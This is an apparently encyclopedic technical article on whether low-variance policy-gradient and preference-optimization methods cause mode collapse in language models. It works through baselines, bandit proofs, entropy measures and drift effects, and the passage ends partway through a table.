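# Does low-variance preference optimization cause mode collapse and loss of diversity?

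## Gradient variance, preference training and output diversity

Preference training adjusts a language model towards responses that people judge to be better. It comes after pretraining on a large body of text and, usually, after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Training changes the model's parameters in many small steps, each along a gradient, which is the direction of change that would most improve a stated objective. Computing the gradient exactly would require scoring every response the model could give, so training programs estimate it from a small sample. Different samples give different estimates, and gradient variance measures how far those estimates scatter around their average.

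Lower gradient variance makes training steadier, and researchers have devised many methods to reduce it. They have also found that models tend to produce less varied output after preference training. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) notes that researchers widely attribute this loss of diversity to training on human feedback. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, a model puts nearly all the probability on one or a few kinds of response, although others would be just as acceptable. Researchers disagree about whether reducing gradient variance causes the loss of diversity, protects against it or has little to do with it.

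### Preference data and the objective

The raw material is a comparison. A labeller reads a prompt x and two responses, and marks one of them, y_w, as better than the other, y_l. Developers commonly use a large set of such comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that assigns any response a single number r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model connects the numbers to the choices by assuming that only the gap between two rewards matters:

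P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training the reward model minimizes −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the dataset. A one-point gap then means a 73% chance that a labeller picks the higher-scoring response. This is a strong assumption, and Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* that real preferences can be cyclic, change with context and vary when the same person answers twice.

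The next step trains the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses to a prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the usual objective:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π

The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. It grows as the policy moves away from the reference model π_ref, normally the supervised fine-tuned model from which training starts, and β sets its strength. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and the penalty helps to keep the policy from piling onto a single high-reward answer. An identity in *Adversarial Training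 for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the link to diversity exact:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ_y π(y|x) log π_ref(y|x)

Here H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. The penalty therefore combines a bonus for spread with a pull towards responses that the reference model makes likely. Average reward alone has no bonus for spread. With the penalty, the objective has an exact solution, called the target distribution, which real training only approaches.

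Lambert (2025) observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty has become less common with the move to verifiable rewards, such as an automatic check that the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Many training recipes that use these rewards omit it.

### Sampling from the policy

One way to pursue the objective is to draw fresh responses from the policy, score them and adjust. The oldest rule for doing so is REINFORCE, which estimates the gradient of the average reward as

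g = r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x), with y drawn from π

REINFORCE estimates the gradient from a finite sample of responses. For each response y, it takes the vector ∇ log π(y|x), which is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely, and scales it by the reward. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true gradient, but it has high variance, some of which is easy to avoid. For example, when all rewards are positive, the update pushes towards every sampled response, including the bad ones, and it takes many samples for the larger pushes to outweigh the smaller ones and give the right direction.

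The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. The remainder, r − b, is the advantage. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, include the short proof that this leaves the average gradient alone, provided b does not depend on the sampled response:

E[b ∇ log π(y|x)] = b Σ_y π(y|x) · ∇π(y|x)/π(y|x) = b ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = b ∇1 = 0

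The probabilities add up to one whatever the parameters are, so their total has no gradient.

In a simple example, a prompt has two possible answers, each with probability 1/2, with rewards of 10 and 9. A single parameter, the logit, sets the log-odds of the 10-point answer. At even odds, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the logit is +1/2 for the 10-point answer and −1/2 for the 9-point answer. With no baseline, the gradient estimate is 10 × 1/2 = 5 when the first answer is sampled and 9 × (−1/2) = −4.5 when the second is. The mean of these estimates is 0.25 and their variance is 4.75², or 22.56, so the standard deviation is nineteen times the mean. Subtracting a baseline of 9.5 from the rewards gives advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. Both samples then give an estimate of exactly 0.25, so the mean is unchanged and the variance falls to zero.

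In this case 9.5 is also the average reward, which is the usual baseline, but it does not always give the least noise. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) uses the exact formula for the minimum-variance baseline, b = E[r ‖∇ log π‖²] / E[‖∇ log π‖²], which weights each reward by the squared length of its gradient. Part of the dispute concerns the difference between this baseline and the average reward. Once the policy in the example favours the better answer by nine to one, the average reward is 9.9 and the minimum-variance baseline is 9.1.

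The methods in common use differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued for using REINFORCE and its multi-sample version, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), in preference training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), with a training run that sampled 64 answers to each question. Below, r_i is the reward of the i-th of K responses to the same prompt.

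| Method | Advantage of response i | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | r_i − b | For instance, a running average of past rewards |
| RLOO | r_i − (sum of the other K − 1 rewards)/(K − 1) | Average of the other responses to the prompt |
| GRPO | (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_K)) / std(r₁, …, r_K) | Average of the whole group |

In the two-answer example with K = 2, RLOO draws the same answer twice half the time, so the advantages and the gradient estimate are zero. Otherwise the advantages are +1 and −1 and the estimate is 0.5. The average is again 0.25, and the variance is 0.0625, compared with 11.28 for two draws of REINFORCE with no baseline. Lambert shows that using GRPO's group average only multiplies the RLOO advantage by (K − 1)/K, even though that average includes the response being evaluated, which seems to violate the proof's condition. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, can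 change the average gradient.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a separate value network to predict the remaining reward at each token (a word or word fragment). PPO uses that prediction as the baseline and clips updates that would move the policy too far at once. Ahmadian and colleagues warn that when PPO also uses the network's predictions in place of actual returns, it reduces variance but introduces bias. These methods also differ in where they apply the KL penalty. Ahmadian and colleagues subtract β log(π/π_ref) from the reward before computing the advantage, while *DeepSeekMath* adds the penalty directly to the loss.

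In the baseline proof, the sum reduces to ∇1, which is zero, only if the responses come from the same policy whose log-probabilities the program differentiates. This matters for large training runs because many systems generate text with separate software or a slightly outdated copy of the model. A constant added to every advantage can then shift the average gradient. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) reports experiments in which setting the net advantage to zero only delayed a runaway rise in entropy, the opposite of collapse. Corrections aimed at the mismatch itself prevented the rise over runs of 100 steps.

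### Fitting stored pairs

The alternative is to skip both the reward model and the sampling, and to fit the policy directly to the stored comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, which allows them to write the reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the remainder into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

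L = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

Each step makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one and gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly.

DPO's gradients are still noisy, but the noise comes from which pairs land in a batch and how the labellers happened to judge them. When a policy trains on its own samples, a response that it has almost stopped producing drops out of the data, along with the evidence that it was good, whereas DPO's stored pairs stay in the dataset however improbable they become. DPO also has no reward baseline to choose, so an argument about baselines does not carry over to it without further work.

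### Four quantities called variance

Much confusion in this area comes from a shared word. Gradient variance, the subject so far, belongs to the estimator.

Developers usually want more reward variance within a group, meaning more spread among the scores of several responses to the same prompt. If all the responses earn the same reward, every advantage in GRPO is zero and, as Mishra and colleagues note, the prompt contributes nothing to the update. For right-or-wrong rewards, *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the expected variance as p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g, where p is the chance of a correct answer and g is the group size. At p = 0.02 and g = 8, the expected variance is 0.017, and about 85% of groups contain no correct answer. The same paper describes a loop in which a policy that has already narrowed produces nearly uniform rewards, which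 leave it almost no gradient to recover with. Low reward variance can therefore be a symptom of collapse, but it is not a dependable one. In experiments with language-model agents, *RAGEN-2* (2026) found only a weak correlation (−0.14) between reward variance and the entropy of the outputs for a given input.

A loss such as DPO's requires the probability of a whole response. For an ordinary language model, this can be computed exactly as a product of token probabilities. For diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several passes, it can only be estimated by sampling, and the variance of that estimate adds noise to the loss. Ye and colleagues use the term "variance-reduced preference optimization" for a related problem. They aim to reduce how much the fitted parameters would change if the labellers had compared a different set of responses. Reducing that variation does not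 imply that the fitted policy will spread its probability more or less widely.

The last quantity is output diversity, meaning how much responses to the same prompt differ from one another. Complaints about lost diversity are about this.

Low gradient variance does not by definition imply low output diversity. In the two-answer example, the policy is as varied as a choice between two answers permits, and its gradient variance is either 22.56 or zero, depending only on the baseline subtracted from the reward. Low diversity can, however, reduce gradient variance. If p is the probability of the better answer, the variance without a baseline is p(1 − p)(10 − p)², which falls to 0.80 when p reaches 0.99. Narrow policies tend to have low gradient variance because they rarely produce anything unexpected. Finding both in a training log is therefore not enough to tell which caused the other. If reducing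 gradient variance does narrow a policy, the effect has to build up over training, as each sampled update changes what the policy samples next.

### Measures of diversity

Policy entropy is the easiest measure to compute, since the training program already has the probabilities. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) defines it both for whole responses, as the average of −log π(y|x), and for the next token given the text so far. Training curves usually show the token version, which can be misleading. Suppose a policy answers a question about banning cars from city centres with one of two memorized 200-token essays, one for and one against, at even odds. Its entropy is one bit per response, or 0.005 bits per token. That looks like near-total collapse, even though the policy argues both sides equally often. A policy that always argues for the ban,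 but in widely varied wording, has much higher entropy.

That second policy would also score well on wording diversity, measured for example by the share of distinct word sequences across responses, but badly on semantic diversity, which concerns differences in meaning. Researchers often estimate semantic diversity by converting each response into a vector with a sentence-embedding model and checking how similar the vectors are. *I've Seen How This Goes* computes a measure of this kind and adds its own, based on how surprising each further response is to a model given the earlier ones. It applies both to four successive training stages of an open model, OLMo-2-7B. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) likewise compares diversity across thirteen checkpoints of the successor model, Olmo 3.

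In practice, as in invented examples, outputs can lose visible variety without a drop in entropy. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) studies flow-based generators, which produce a sample by gradually transforming noise. The noise schedule fixes their policy entropy in advance, so it stayed constant during training, yet their outputs still converged on a single high-reward type. Language models have no such fixed schedule, so the result does not transfer directly, but it shows that measuring entropy is no substitute for examining the outputs.

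For tasks with right answers, the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A policy that always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 50%. A policy with a 30% chance of solving each problem has a pass@1 of 30% but a pass@10 of 97%. Petrenko and colleagues describe how reinforcement learning often raises pass@1 above that of the base model while lowering pass@k. Variety raises pass@k only when it makes at least one correct answer more likely, so ten different wrong answers score zero, and ten correct proofs by different methods score no higher than one.

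### Three positions

One view is that reducing variance can narrow a policy. Chung and colleagues show that even the minimum-variance baseline can leave a policy committed to an inferior answer that it happened to sample early. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) argues the opposite, that noise accumulating over many updates is itself a main cause of lost entropy, so better advantage estimates protect diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing average reward, whichever estimator is used.

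## The case that cutting variance narrows exploration

When a policy trains on its own samples, an early update in favour of a mediocre response makes that response more frequent, so later updates may favour it again before the policy samples a better one. Reducing the variance of the updates may strengthen this feedback loop. The best support for this concern is a proof that, in one small problem, the baseline with the least gradient variance can trap the policy on an inferior answer forever, while a noisier baseline never does. Two less rigorous arguments are that low noise speeds the policy towards a narrow optimum and that noise is itself a form of exploration.

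### The three-armed bandit

The proof comes from Chung and colleagues and concerns a bandit, a learning problem with a fixed set of actions, called arms, and no prompts. Theirs has three arms, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy has one parameter θ per arm and draws each arm with probability proportional to e^θ. They trained it with natural policy gradient, a version of REINFORCE that adjusts each update for how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. In this bandit, drawing arm i changes only that arm's parameter:

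θ_i ← θ_i + α(r_i − b)/π_i

Here α is the step size, b is the baseline and π_i is the arm's current probability. Dividing by π_i compensates for infrequent draws, so an arm that the policy draws 1% of the time gets a large update when it is drawn.

The policy started with a probability of 88% on the worthless arm, 12% on the 0.7 arm and only 0.6% on the best arm. Chung and colleagues plotted 15 runs for each of four baselines. Some runs ended on the 0.7 arm with the minimum-variance baseline and with a baseline half a point lower, where the policies became nearly deterministic very quickly. Every run reached the best arm with a baseline half a point above the minimum-variance one. Every run also did so with the value baseline, which is the policy's average reward, but progress was slow.

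Their Theorem 1 shows that the policy has a positive probability of converging to the wrong arm with the minimum-variance baseline, so the failures were not an artifact of the 15 runs. With a different, higher-variance baseline, the policy converges to the best arm with probability 1.

The proof of failure starts with all three arms equally likely, so the minimum-variance baseline is the average reward, about 0.57. Drawing the 0.7 arm therefore gives a positive advantage of 0.13 and makes that arm more likely. As its probability grows, its gradient shrinks, and the minimum-variance formula gives its reward less weight. The baseline then falls towards 0.5, the average of the other two rewards, and the 0.7 arm's advantage rises towards 0.2. Each further draw raises the arm's parameter by at least a fixed amount, so the probability of drawing another arm shrinks exponentially. The sum of that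 probability over all future steps is finite, which leaves a positive probability that the policy never draws another arm.

Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 always succeeds. Chung and colleagues call this a gap baseline because it lies between the second-best and best rewards. Drawing the best arm raises its probability, and drawing either of the other arms lowers that arm's probability, so every draw makes the best arm more likely.

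The difference is easiest to see once the policy favors a suboptimal arm. The table shows the advantage each draw would produce under a policy that puts probabilities of 5%, 90% and 5% on the arms worth 1, 0.7 and 0. The last column is the variance of the natural-gradient update.

| Baseline | Draw worth 1 | Draw worth 0.7 | Draw worth 0 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 (minimum variance) | +0.49 | +0.19 | −0.51 | 6.2 |
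| 0.68 (average reward) | +0.32 | +0.02 | −0.68 | 7.0 |
| 0.85 (in the gap) | +0.15 | −0.15 | −0.85 | 9.4 |
| 0.16 (as far below the minimum as 0.85 is above it) | +0.84 | +0.54 | −0.16 | 9.4 |

The policy draws the 0.7 arm nine times in ten, so the updates in that arm's column largely determine what happens next. With the minimum-variance baseline, they keep raising the probability of an arm that already dominates. With the average reward as the baseline, they barely change that probability, and with the gap baseline, they lower it. Chung and colleagues call an update committal when it raises the probability of whatever the policy sampled, regardless of quality.

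### Which side of the minimum

The bottom two rows of the table contain the main reply to this worry. Their baselines, 0.85 and 0.16, are equally far above and below the variance-minimizing baseline, and because variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, they have exactly the same variance. Yet 0.85 pushes the dominant arm down, while 0.16 pushes it up harder than any other row does. Chung and colleagues made their half-point shifts symmetric in the same way to rule out variance as the explanation. Their result refutes both the idea that less variance is always better and the idea that low variance itself narrows a policy. The narrowing depends on whether the baseline lies above or below the reward of the arm on which the policy might settle.

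With only two arms, minimum variance is the safe choice. Chung and colleagues also studied a two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 and 0, where the minimum-variance baseline is 1 − p and p is the probability of drawing the better arm. Whichever arm the policy draws, the update moves its single parameter by exactly +α towards the better arm, so the variance is zero and success is certain. Success is guaranteed because 1 − p always lies between 0 and 1, which makes the minimum-variance baseline a gap baseline in this bandit. Shifting the baseline down by more than 1 makes permanent failure possible, while shifting it up by the same amount gives the same variance without that risk. The upward shift still weakens the guarantee, because the policy can approach the best arm and then slip back.

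The theorem also establishes only that the probability of failure is positive, and that probability can be very small. With the step size from the plots, 0.025, the chance of drawing only the 0.7 arm from an even start is below one in 10⁶⁰. A policy can get stuck by less direct routes, but when Chung and colleagues ran 40 trials from an even start, the minimum-variance baseline performed very well. The failures they saw came mostly from starting points that already favoured inferior arms. Those failures are still relevant to language models, which may well favour inferior answers to a hard question after supervised fine-tuning.

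### Why the value baseline keeps the best action alive

GRPO and RLOO use averages of sampled rewards as baselines, so the value baseline is more relevant to language models than the minimum-variance one. Chung and colleagues give a formula for the difference between the two. The value baseline is higher whenever high-reward actions have smaller gradients, which usually becomes true as training makes those actions common. This was the case in the earlier example with rewards of 10 and 9. The baselines in common use therefore tend to be higher than the minimum-variance one, which discourages the policy from committing to an action.

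Mei and colleagues (2023) turned this observation into a guarantee in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*. They first asked how fast a policy can commit to one action before it risks never trying another. Suppose the policy keeps drawing the same action by chance. If the total probability of all other actions falls like 1/t, where t is the number of draws, those probabilities add up to infinity over time, so the policy is certain to try something else eventually. If the total falls faster, like 1/t² or another higher power, the policy can repeat the same action forever. For example, if the total is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the chance of never drawing another action is exactly one half.

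Natural policy gradient with positive rewards and no baseline far exceeds this limit. Each draw adds at least a constant to the action's parameter, so the probability left for the other actions shrinks exponentially. The value baseline slows this down. When one action has nearly all the probability, the average reward nearly equals that action's reward, so its advantage is close to zero. Repeated draws then raise its parameter only like log t, and the probability left for the other actions falls no faster than 1/t. Mei and colleagues prove that, as a result, the probability of the best action never sinks to zero and the policy converges to that action with probability 1.

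Mei and colleagues conclude that the value baseline works by making updates less aggressive. Reduced variance cannot be the explanation, because the variance of these natural-gradient updates grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic, with or without the baseline. Chung and Thomas co-wrote both this paper and the original bandit paper, so the later result refines a worry they helped raise.

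The guaranteed recovery can be too slow to help in practice. In a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the policy started with 88% probability on an action worth 0.95, when the best was worth 0.97. It took about eight million iterations to leave the inferior action. Each iteration used only one sample, but a policy that will recover in the limit can still look collapsed throughout a realistic training run.

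### The speed argument

The next argument is that less noise simply gets the policy to its destination sooner. Chung and colleagues quote a standard result from optimization theory, which puts a floor under the expected improvement from one step:

expected gain ≥ (α − Lα²/2) · G − (Lα²/2) · V

G is the squared length of the true gradient, V is the gradient variance and L measures how sharply the objective can curve. The step size that maximizes the guaranteed gain is G / (L(G + V)), so less variance permits a larger step. In the example with rewards of 10 and 9, G is 0.0625, and V is 22.56 without a baseline and zero with a baseline of 9.5. Removing the noise makes the best step 362 times larger and raises the guaranteed gain by the same factor. If the objective favours a narrow policy, a developer who uses the larger step will reach one much sooner.

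The arithmetic is correct, but it concerns how soon a policy narrows, not how narrow it becomes. If two training runs follow the same path at different speeds, the faster one will look less diverse after the same number of steps, but the two will be equally diverse at the same reward. Lower variance alone also leaves the average update unchanged, so the policy narrows sooner only if the developer chooses a larger step.

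Large steps are more dangerous when the updates are noisy. In their two-armed bandit, Chung and colleagues set the baseline to −1, which makes every update committal, and ran 100 trials of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of trials that got stuck on the worse arm rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size increased. Mei and colleagues describe a similar pattern in natural policy gradient. With exact gradients, it converges exponentially fast to the best action, but the same speed can lock it onto a bad one when it relies on samples. In both cases, the harm comes from combining speed with sampling noise, which gives little reason to keep the noise.

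### Noise as exploration

Random updates could serve as experiments. A noisy gradient will sometimes push the policy somewhere the true gradient would not, and the policy may find something good there. The gap baseline seems to fit this idea, since it has higher variance and a perfect record.

The table contains a counterexample, since a baseline of 0.16 is as noisy as one of 0.85 and is the worst of the four. Noise in a policy gradient is also a poor substitute for exploration because it comes from the policy's own draws. An arm the policy never draws gives no information about its reward, however noisy the estimates are. The noise can even make good responses die out by chance.

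Experiments with language models have found benefits from noise, but in the weights rather than in the gradient estimator. *QeRL* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on models whose weights have been rounded to four bits each to save memory. The rounding errors disturb the model's calculations, which flattens its distribution over next tokens and raises its entropy. The method also adds random noise to the weights, drawing it afresh for each forward pass and reducing its scale as training proceeds. A developer could add this noise and still use the lowest-variance baseline available.

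The accuracy results are also mixed. The table shows scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, for two sizes of Qwen2.5. All rows except the last are for models trained with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. NF4, MXFP4 and NVFP4 are four-bit formats.

| Weights during training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 76.1 | 88.1 |
| NF4 | 76.1 | 85.0 |
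| MXFP4 | 73.4 | 86.4 |
| NVFP4 | 83.3 | 88.5 |
| NVFP4 with added noise | 83.7 | 90.8 |
| 16-bit, training all parameters | 84.4 | 91.2 |

Rounding introduces errors in all three formats, but only NVFP4 beat ordinary 16-bit LoRA. On a harder set of benchmarks, the added noise raised the 14B model's average score from 40.5 to 42.0 but lowered the 7B model's from 37.0 to 36.4. Training all the parameters at 16 bits, with no deliberate noise, gave the best average at every size. These are scores for single answers, so they cannot show whether the models found a wider range of solutions. Higher entropy would not be enough to show this either, because *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that performance can stop improving while entropy remains high.

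Chung and colleagues favour a more direct remedy, exploring through the choice of samples. Their policy trains on draws from a separate distribution that gives every arm some minimum probability, and importance weights correct the updates for the mismatch. Natural policy gradient then converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline, as long as that minimum does not shrink too fast. One such distribution mixes the current policy equally with uniform choice. This increases gradient variance while the policy is still broad, but when the policy is nearly deterministic, which is where policies get stuck, it greatly reduces variance while improving exploration.

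### From bandits to language models

The proof does not carry over directly to language-model training, which mostly uses ordinary gradients, without the division by π_i. When one action dominates, its ordinary gradient shrinks along with the probability of the other actions, so the policy commits much more slowly. Chung and colleagues prove that in the two-armed bandit the ordinary gradient eventually reaches the better arm with any bounded baseline, if the step size shrinks suitably. Some of their three-armed runs still failed to find the best arm in the time allowed. In a navigation task with four rooms and three goals, low baselines made entropy fall faster and trapped some agents when training used natural gradients, but the same shifts made little difference with ordinary gradients. When they scaled the shifts to the size of the advantages, higher baselines did preserve entropy, but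 the agents earned less reward.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports the closest parallel in language models to the committal effect. It separates training on right-or-wrong rewards into reinforcing correct answers and penalizing wrong ones. Reinforcing only the correct answers raised pass@1 but reduced pass@k at large k, while penalizing only the wrong answers improved pass@k across the whole range of k. With rewards of 1 and 0, these methods correspond to baselines of 0 and 1, respectively. The baseline does not change the average gradient on fresh samples from the policy, so the difference in diversity must come from finite samples or other details of training, as the bandit results would lead one to expect.

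Negative updates do not always protect diversity. *BAPO* (2025) reports that when PPO-style clipping was loosened to allow more penalties on already improbable tokens, entropy collapsed faster and performance fell. This is compatible with negative updates protecting diversity in other cases, since penalizing a dominant response spreads its probability over the alternatives. When the penalized response is rare, its small share of probability goes mostly to responses that are already likely.

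The advice to set the baseline high can also reverse when the policy trains on stored samples, or on samples from an outdated copy of itself. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where such training ends if it applies no importance weights. For a policy with one parameter per response, and a baseline b below the average reward r̄ of the stored samples, the final probability of response y is

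π(y) = max(μ(y)(r(y) − b) − τ, 0) / (r̄ − b)

where μ(y) is how often y occurs in the stored samples and τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that the samples come from the policy in the first table, with 5%, 90% and 5% on the arms worth 1, 0.7 and 0. With a baseline of 0, training ends with 7% on the best arm and 93% on the 0.7 arm. With a baseline of 0.67, just under the average of 0.68, all the probability goes to the 0.7 arm and the best arm disappears. The 0.7 arm is so common in the data that its many small pushes outweigh the few large ones for the best arm, and the data do not change as the policy does. Arnal and colleagues therefore recommend a low baseline for stored data, at some cost in speed.

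*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) makes a different recommendation for a method that limits the damage from negative examples by giving them less weight as the policy moves away from them. Le Roux also co-wrote the bandit paper. The team trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K with rewards of +1 and −1, and varied the baseline on fixed datasets in which 10% or 50% of the answers were correct. Apart from an overall scale, changing the baseline has the same effect on the objective as changing the proportion of correct answers. Setting the baseline to the average reward always gives an effective proportion of one half, but accuracy peaked at an effective proportion of 10% to 20%, which requires a baseline above the average. In the half-correct dataset, where the average reward is 0, that means a baseline of 0.6 to 0.8. This supports the view that baselines do more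 than reduce variance, although the team measured the accuracy of single answers, not diversity.

A more recent experiment addresses the question more directly by changing the baseline in GRPO and tracking pass@16. In *One Offset, Two Directions*, Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026) had a model propose four strategies for each mathematics problem and sampled eight solutions with each strategy. The control run used the average reward of all 32 solutions as the baseline. One variant moved each solution's baseline 30% of the way towards the average reward for its strategy, which reduced the differences in advantage between strategies to 0.7 times their size in the control run. The other moved it equally far in the opposite direction, which enlarged them to 1.3 times. The spread of advantages is only a rough guide to gradient variance, but the first variant should be the least noisy of the three runs and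 the second the noisiest.

In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the lower-variance variant had a slightly higher pass@16 than the control run on both models. It should have scored lower if cutting variance narrowed the search for solutions. Averaged over four competition benchmarks, pass@16 on Qwen3-8B-Base was 50.0% for the control, 51.2% for the lower-variance variant and 53.7% for the higher-variance one. On Olmo3-7B-Base the figures were 55.3%, 56.7% and 57.9%. Adding more variance did not reliably help. When the higher-variance variant's setting was raised from 30% to 70% on the Qwen model, pass@16 fell to 47.0%, below the control.

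## The case that sampling noise is what destroys diversity

Sampling noise can narrow a policy even when the reward doesn't favour one good answer over another. Each update uses a finite sample, which by chance contains more of one good answer and less of another than the policy's probabilities predict. The update makes the overrepresented answer more likely, and the next sample comes from the altered policy. If these chance differences accumulate, equally good answers can disappear. On this view, high gradient variance causes collapse, and a better baseline slows it by reducing that variance.

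### Random loss of equally good answers

Suppose a policy gives one of two equally good answers, A or B, and a program refits it in rounds. Each round draws N responses and sets the new probabilities to the frequencies in that sample. If A had probability p before a round, its expected probability afterwards is still p, so nothing favours either answer. Variety falls all the same. One measure of it is the chance that two independent draws differ, which is 2p(1 − p). After a round, its expected value is

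E[2p′(1 − p′)] = 2p(1 − p) · (1 − 1/N)

Drawing two responses from the refitted policy is the same as picking two of the N stored responses at random, with replacement. With probability 1/N, both picks are the same stored response and cannot differ. Otherwise, they differ as often as two draws from the old policy did. If A and B start out equally likely, the chance that two draws differ is 0.5. After ten rounds, it is 0.13 with N = 8 and 0.43 with N = 64. If an answer is missing from the stored responses in any round, its probability is zero from then on. A and B are equally likely to vanish, so the average over many training runs stays at fifty-fifty, even though each run eventually produces only one answer.

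Population geneticists call this process genetic drift. In their standard model, the Wright-Fisher model, each generation of a fixed-size population copies its genes at random from the last. A gene variant that doesn't affect survival eventually either takes over or disappears, and this happens sooner in small populations. The responses sampled for a prompt correspond to the population, and reward corresponds to natural selection.

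Real training does not refit the policy from scratch each round. If the policy moves a fraction α of the way towards the sample frequencies, variety is multiplied by 1 − α²/N each round. With N = 8, full refitting (α = 1) halves variety in about five rounds, whereas α = 0.1 takes about 550. A developer who responds to a lower-variance gradient by taking larger steps may therefore lose much of the protection against drift, because the loss of variety per round grows with the square of the step size.

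### Why updates that average zero lower entropy

Huang and colleagues extend the argument to gradient training in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* and call the effect variance accumulation. They start with iterative self-distillation, in which a policy repeatedly samples responses and trains on them as though all were correct. This is REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for every response and no baseline. The average gradient is zero, for the same reason that a baseline does not change the average gradient, but individual updates are not zero.

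Their theorem concerns the expected entropy H after one such update. If entropy is a concave function of the parameters along every update that the sample could produce, then

E[H(new policy)] ≤ H(old policy) − μη² · Tr(F) / (2m)

Here η is the step size, m is the number of samples and μ is a lower bound on how strongly entropy curves downwards. Tr(F) is the average squared length of ∇ log π, so it measures how noisy a single sample is. The proof uses the defining property of a concave curve, that scattering points evenly around a centre lowers their average height. As in the refitting example, the entropy loss grows with the square of the step size and shrinks as the number of samples grows.

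The condition limits where the theorem applies, because entropy is always concave in the probabilities but not always in the parameters that gradient training changes. For a two-answer policy with a single logit, entropy is concave only while the likelier answer has a probability below about 82%. Above that, small logit changes that average to zero slightly raise expected entropy. The theorem therefore explains how a fairly balanced policy starts to narrow better than how a narrow policy loses its remaining diversity. Huang and colleagues assume the condition and do not derive it for a language model, so their claim about long training runs rests on experiments.

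The most surprising of these gives every sample a reward of −1. The theorem predicts that entropy will fall, because the average gradient is still zero and the noise is just as large. One might expect entropy to rise instead, since the policy samples its likely responses most often and so penalizes them most often.

A two-answer policy shows how both can be true. Suppose it gives the common answer 70% of the time and the step size is 1. When it samples the common answer, that answer's probability drops to 63% and entropy rises from 0.88 to 0.95 bits. The other 30% of the time, it samples the rare answer, which raises the common answer's probability to 82% and cuts entropy to 0.67 bits. Average entropy after the update is 0.86 bits, lower than at the start, because the falls are less frequent but large enough to outweigh the rises.

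Huang and colleagues report this pattern in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which they trained on GSM8K with plain gradient descent. Under the −1 reward, entropy fell rarely but sharply, and it declined over the long run. They also considered a student model that learns from a frozen copy of itself. On-policy distillation weights the student's own samples by how much the two models' log-probabilities differ, so every update is zero while the models are identical. Ordinary fine-tuning on the copy's samples is noisy, but its target stays fixed. They conclude that accumulation requires both noise and a target that moves with the policy. They ran these experiments with a single random seed, which is weak evidence for a claim about averages.

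### What a baseline removes

With a group-mean baseline, a group whose rewards are all equal produces no update, whatever mix of answers it contains. The baseline therefore stops the drift in both examples above, where all rewards are equal.

Some drift remains in groups that mix right and wrong answers. Suppose A and B are both correct, currently equally likely, and each has its own logit. If a group of K responses contains n_A copies of A, n_B copies of B and n_C wrong answers, the group-mean baseline changes the gap between the two logits by

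(n_A − n_B)/K · n_C/K

per unit of step size. Without a baseline, and with rewards of 1 and 0, the change is simply (n_A − n_B)/K. The baseline thus multiplies the accidental push by the share of wrong answers in the group. GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the push again. The table gives the change in the gap for several groups of eight.

| Sampled group | No baseline | Group mean | Group mean and GRPO's division |
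|---|---|---|---|
| 6 A, 2 B, 0 wrong | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 A, 2 B, 1 wrong | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 3 A, 1 B, 4 wrong | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 1 A, 0 B, 7 wrong | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

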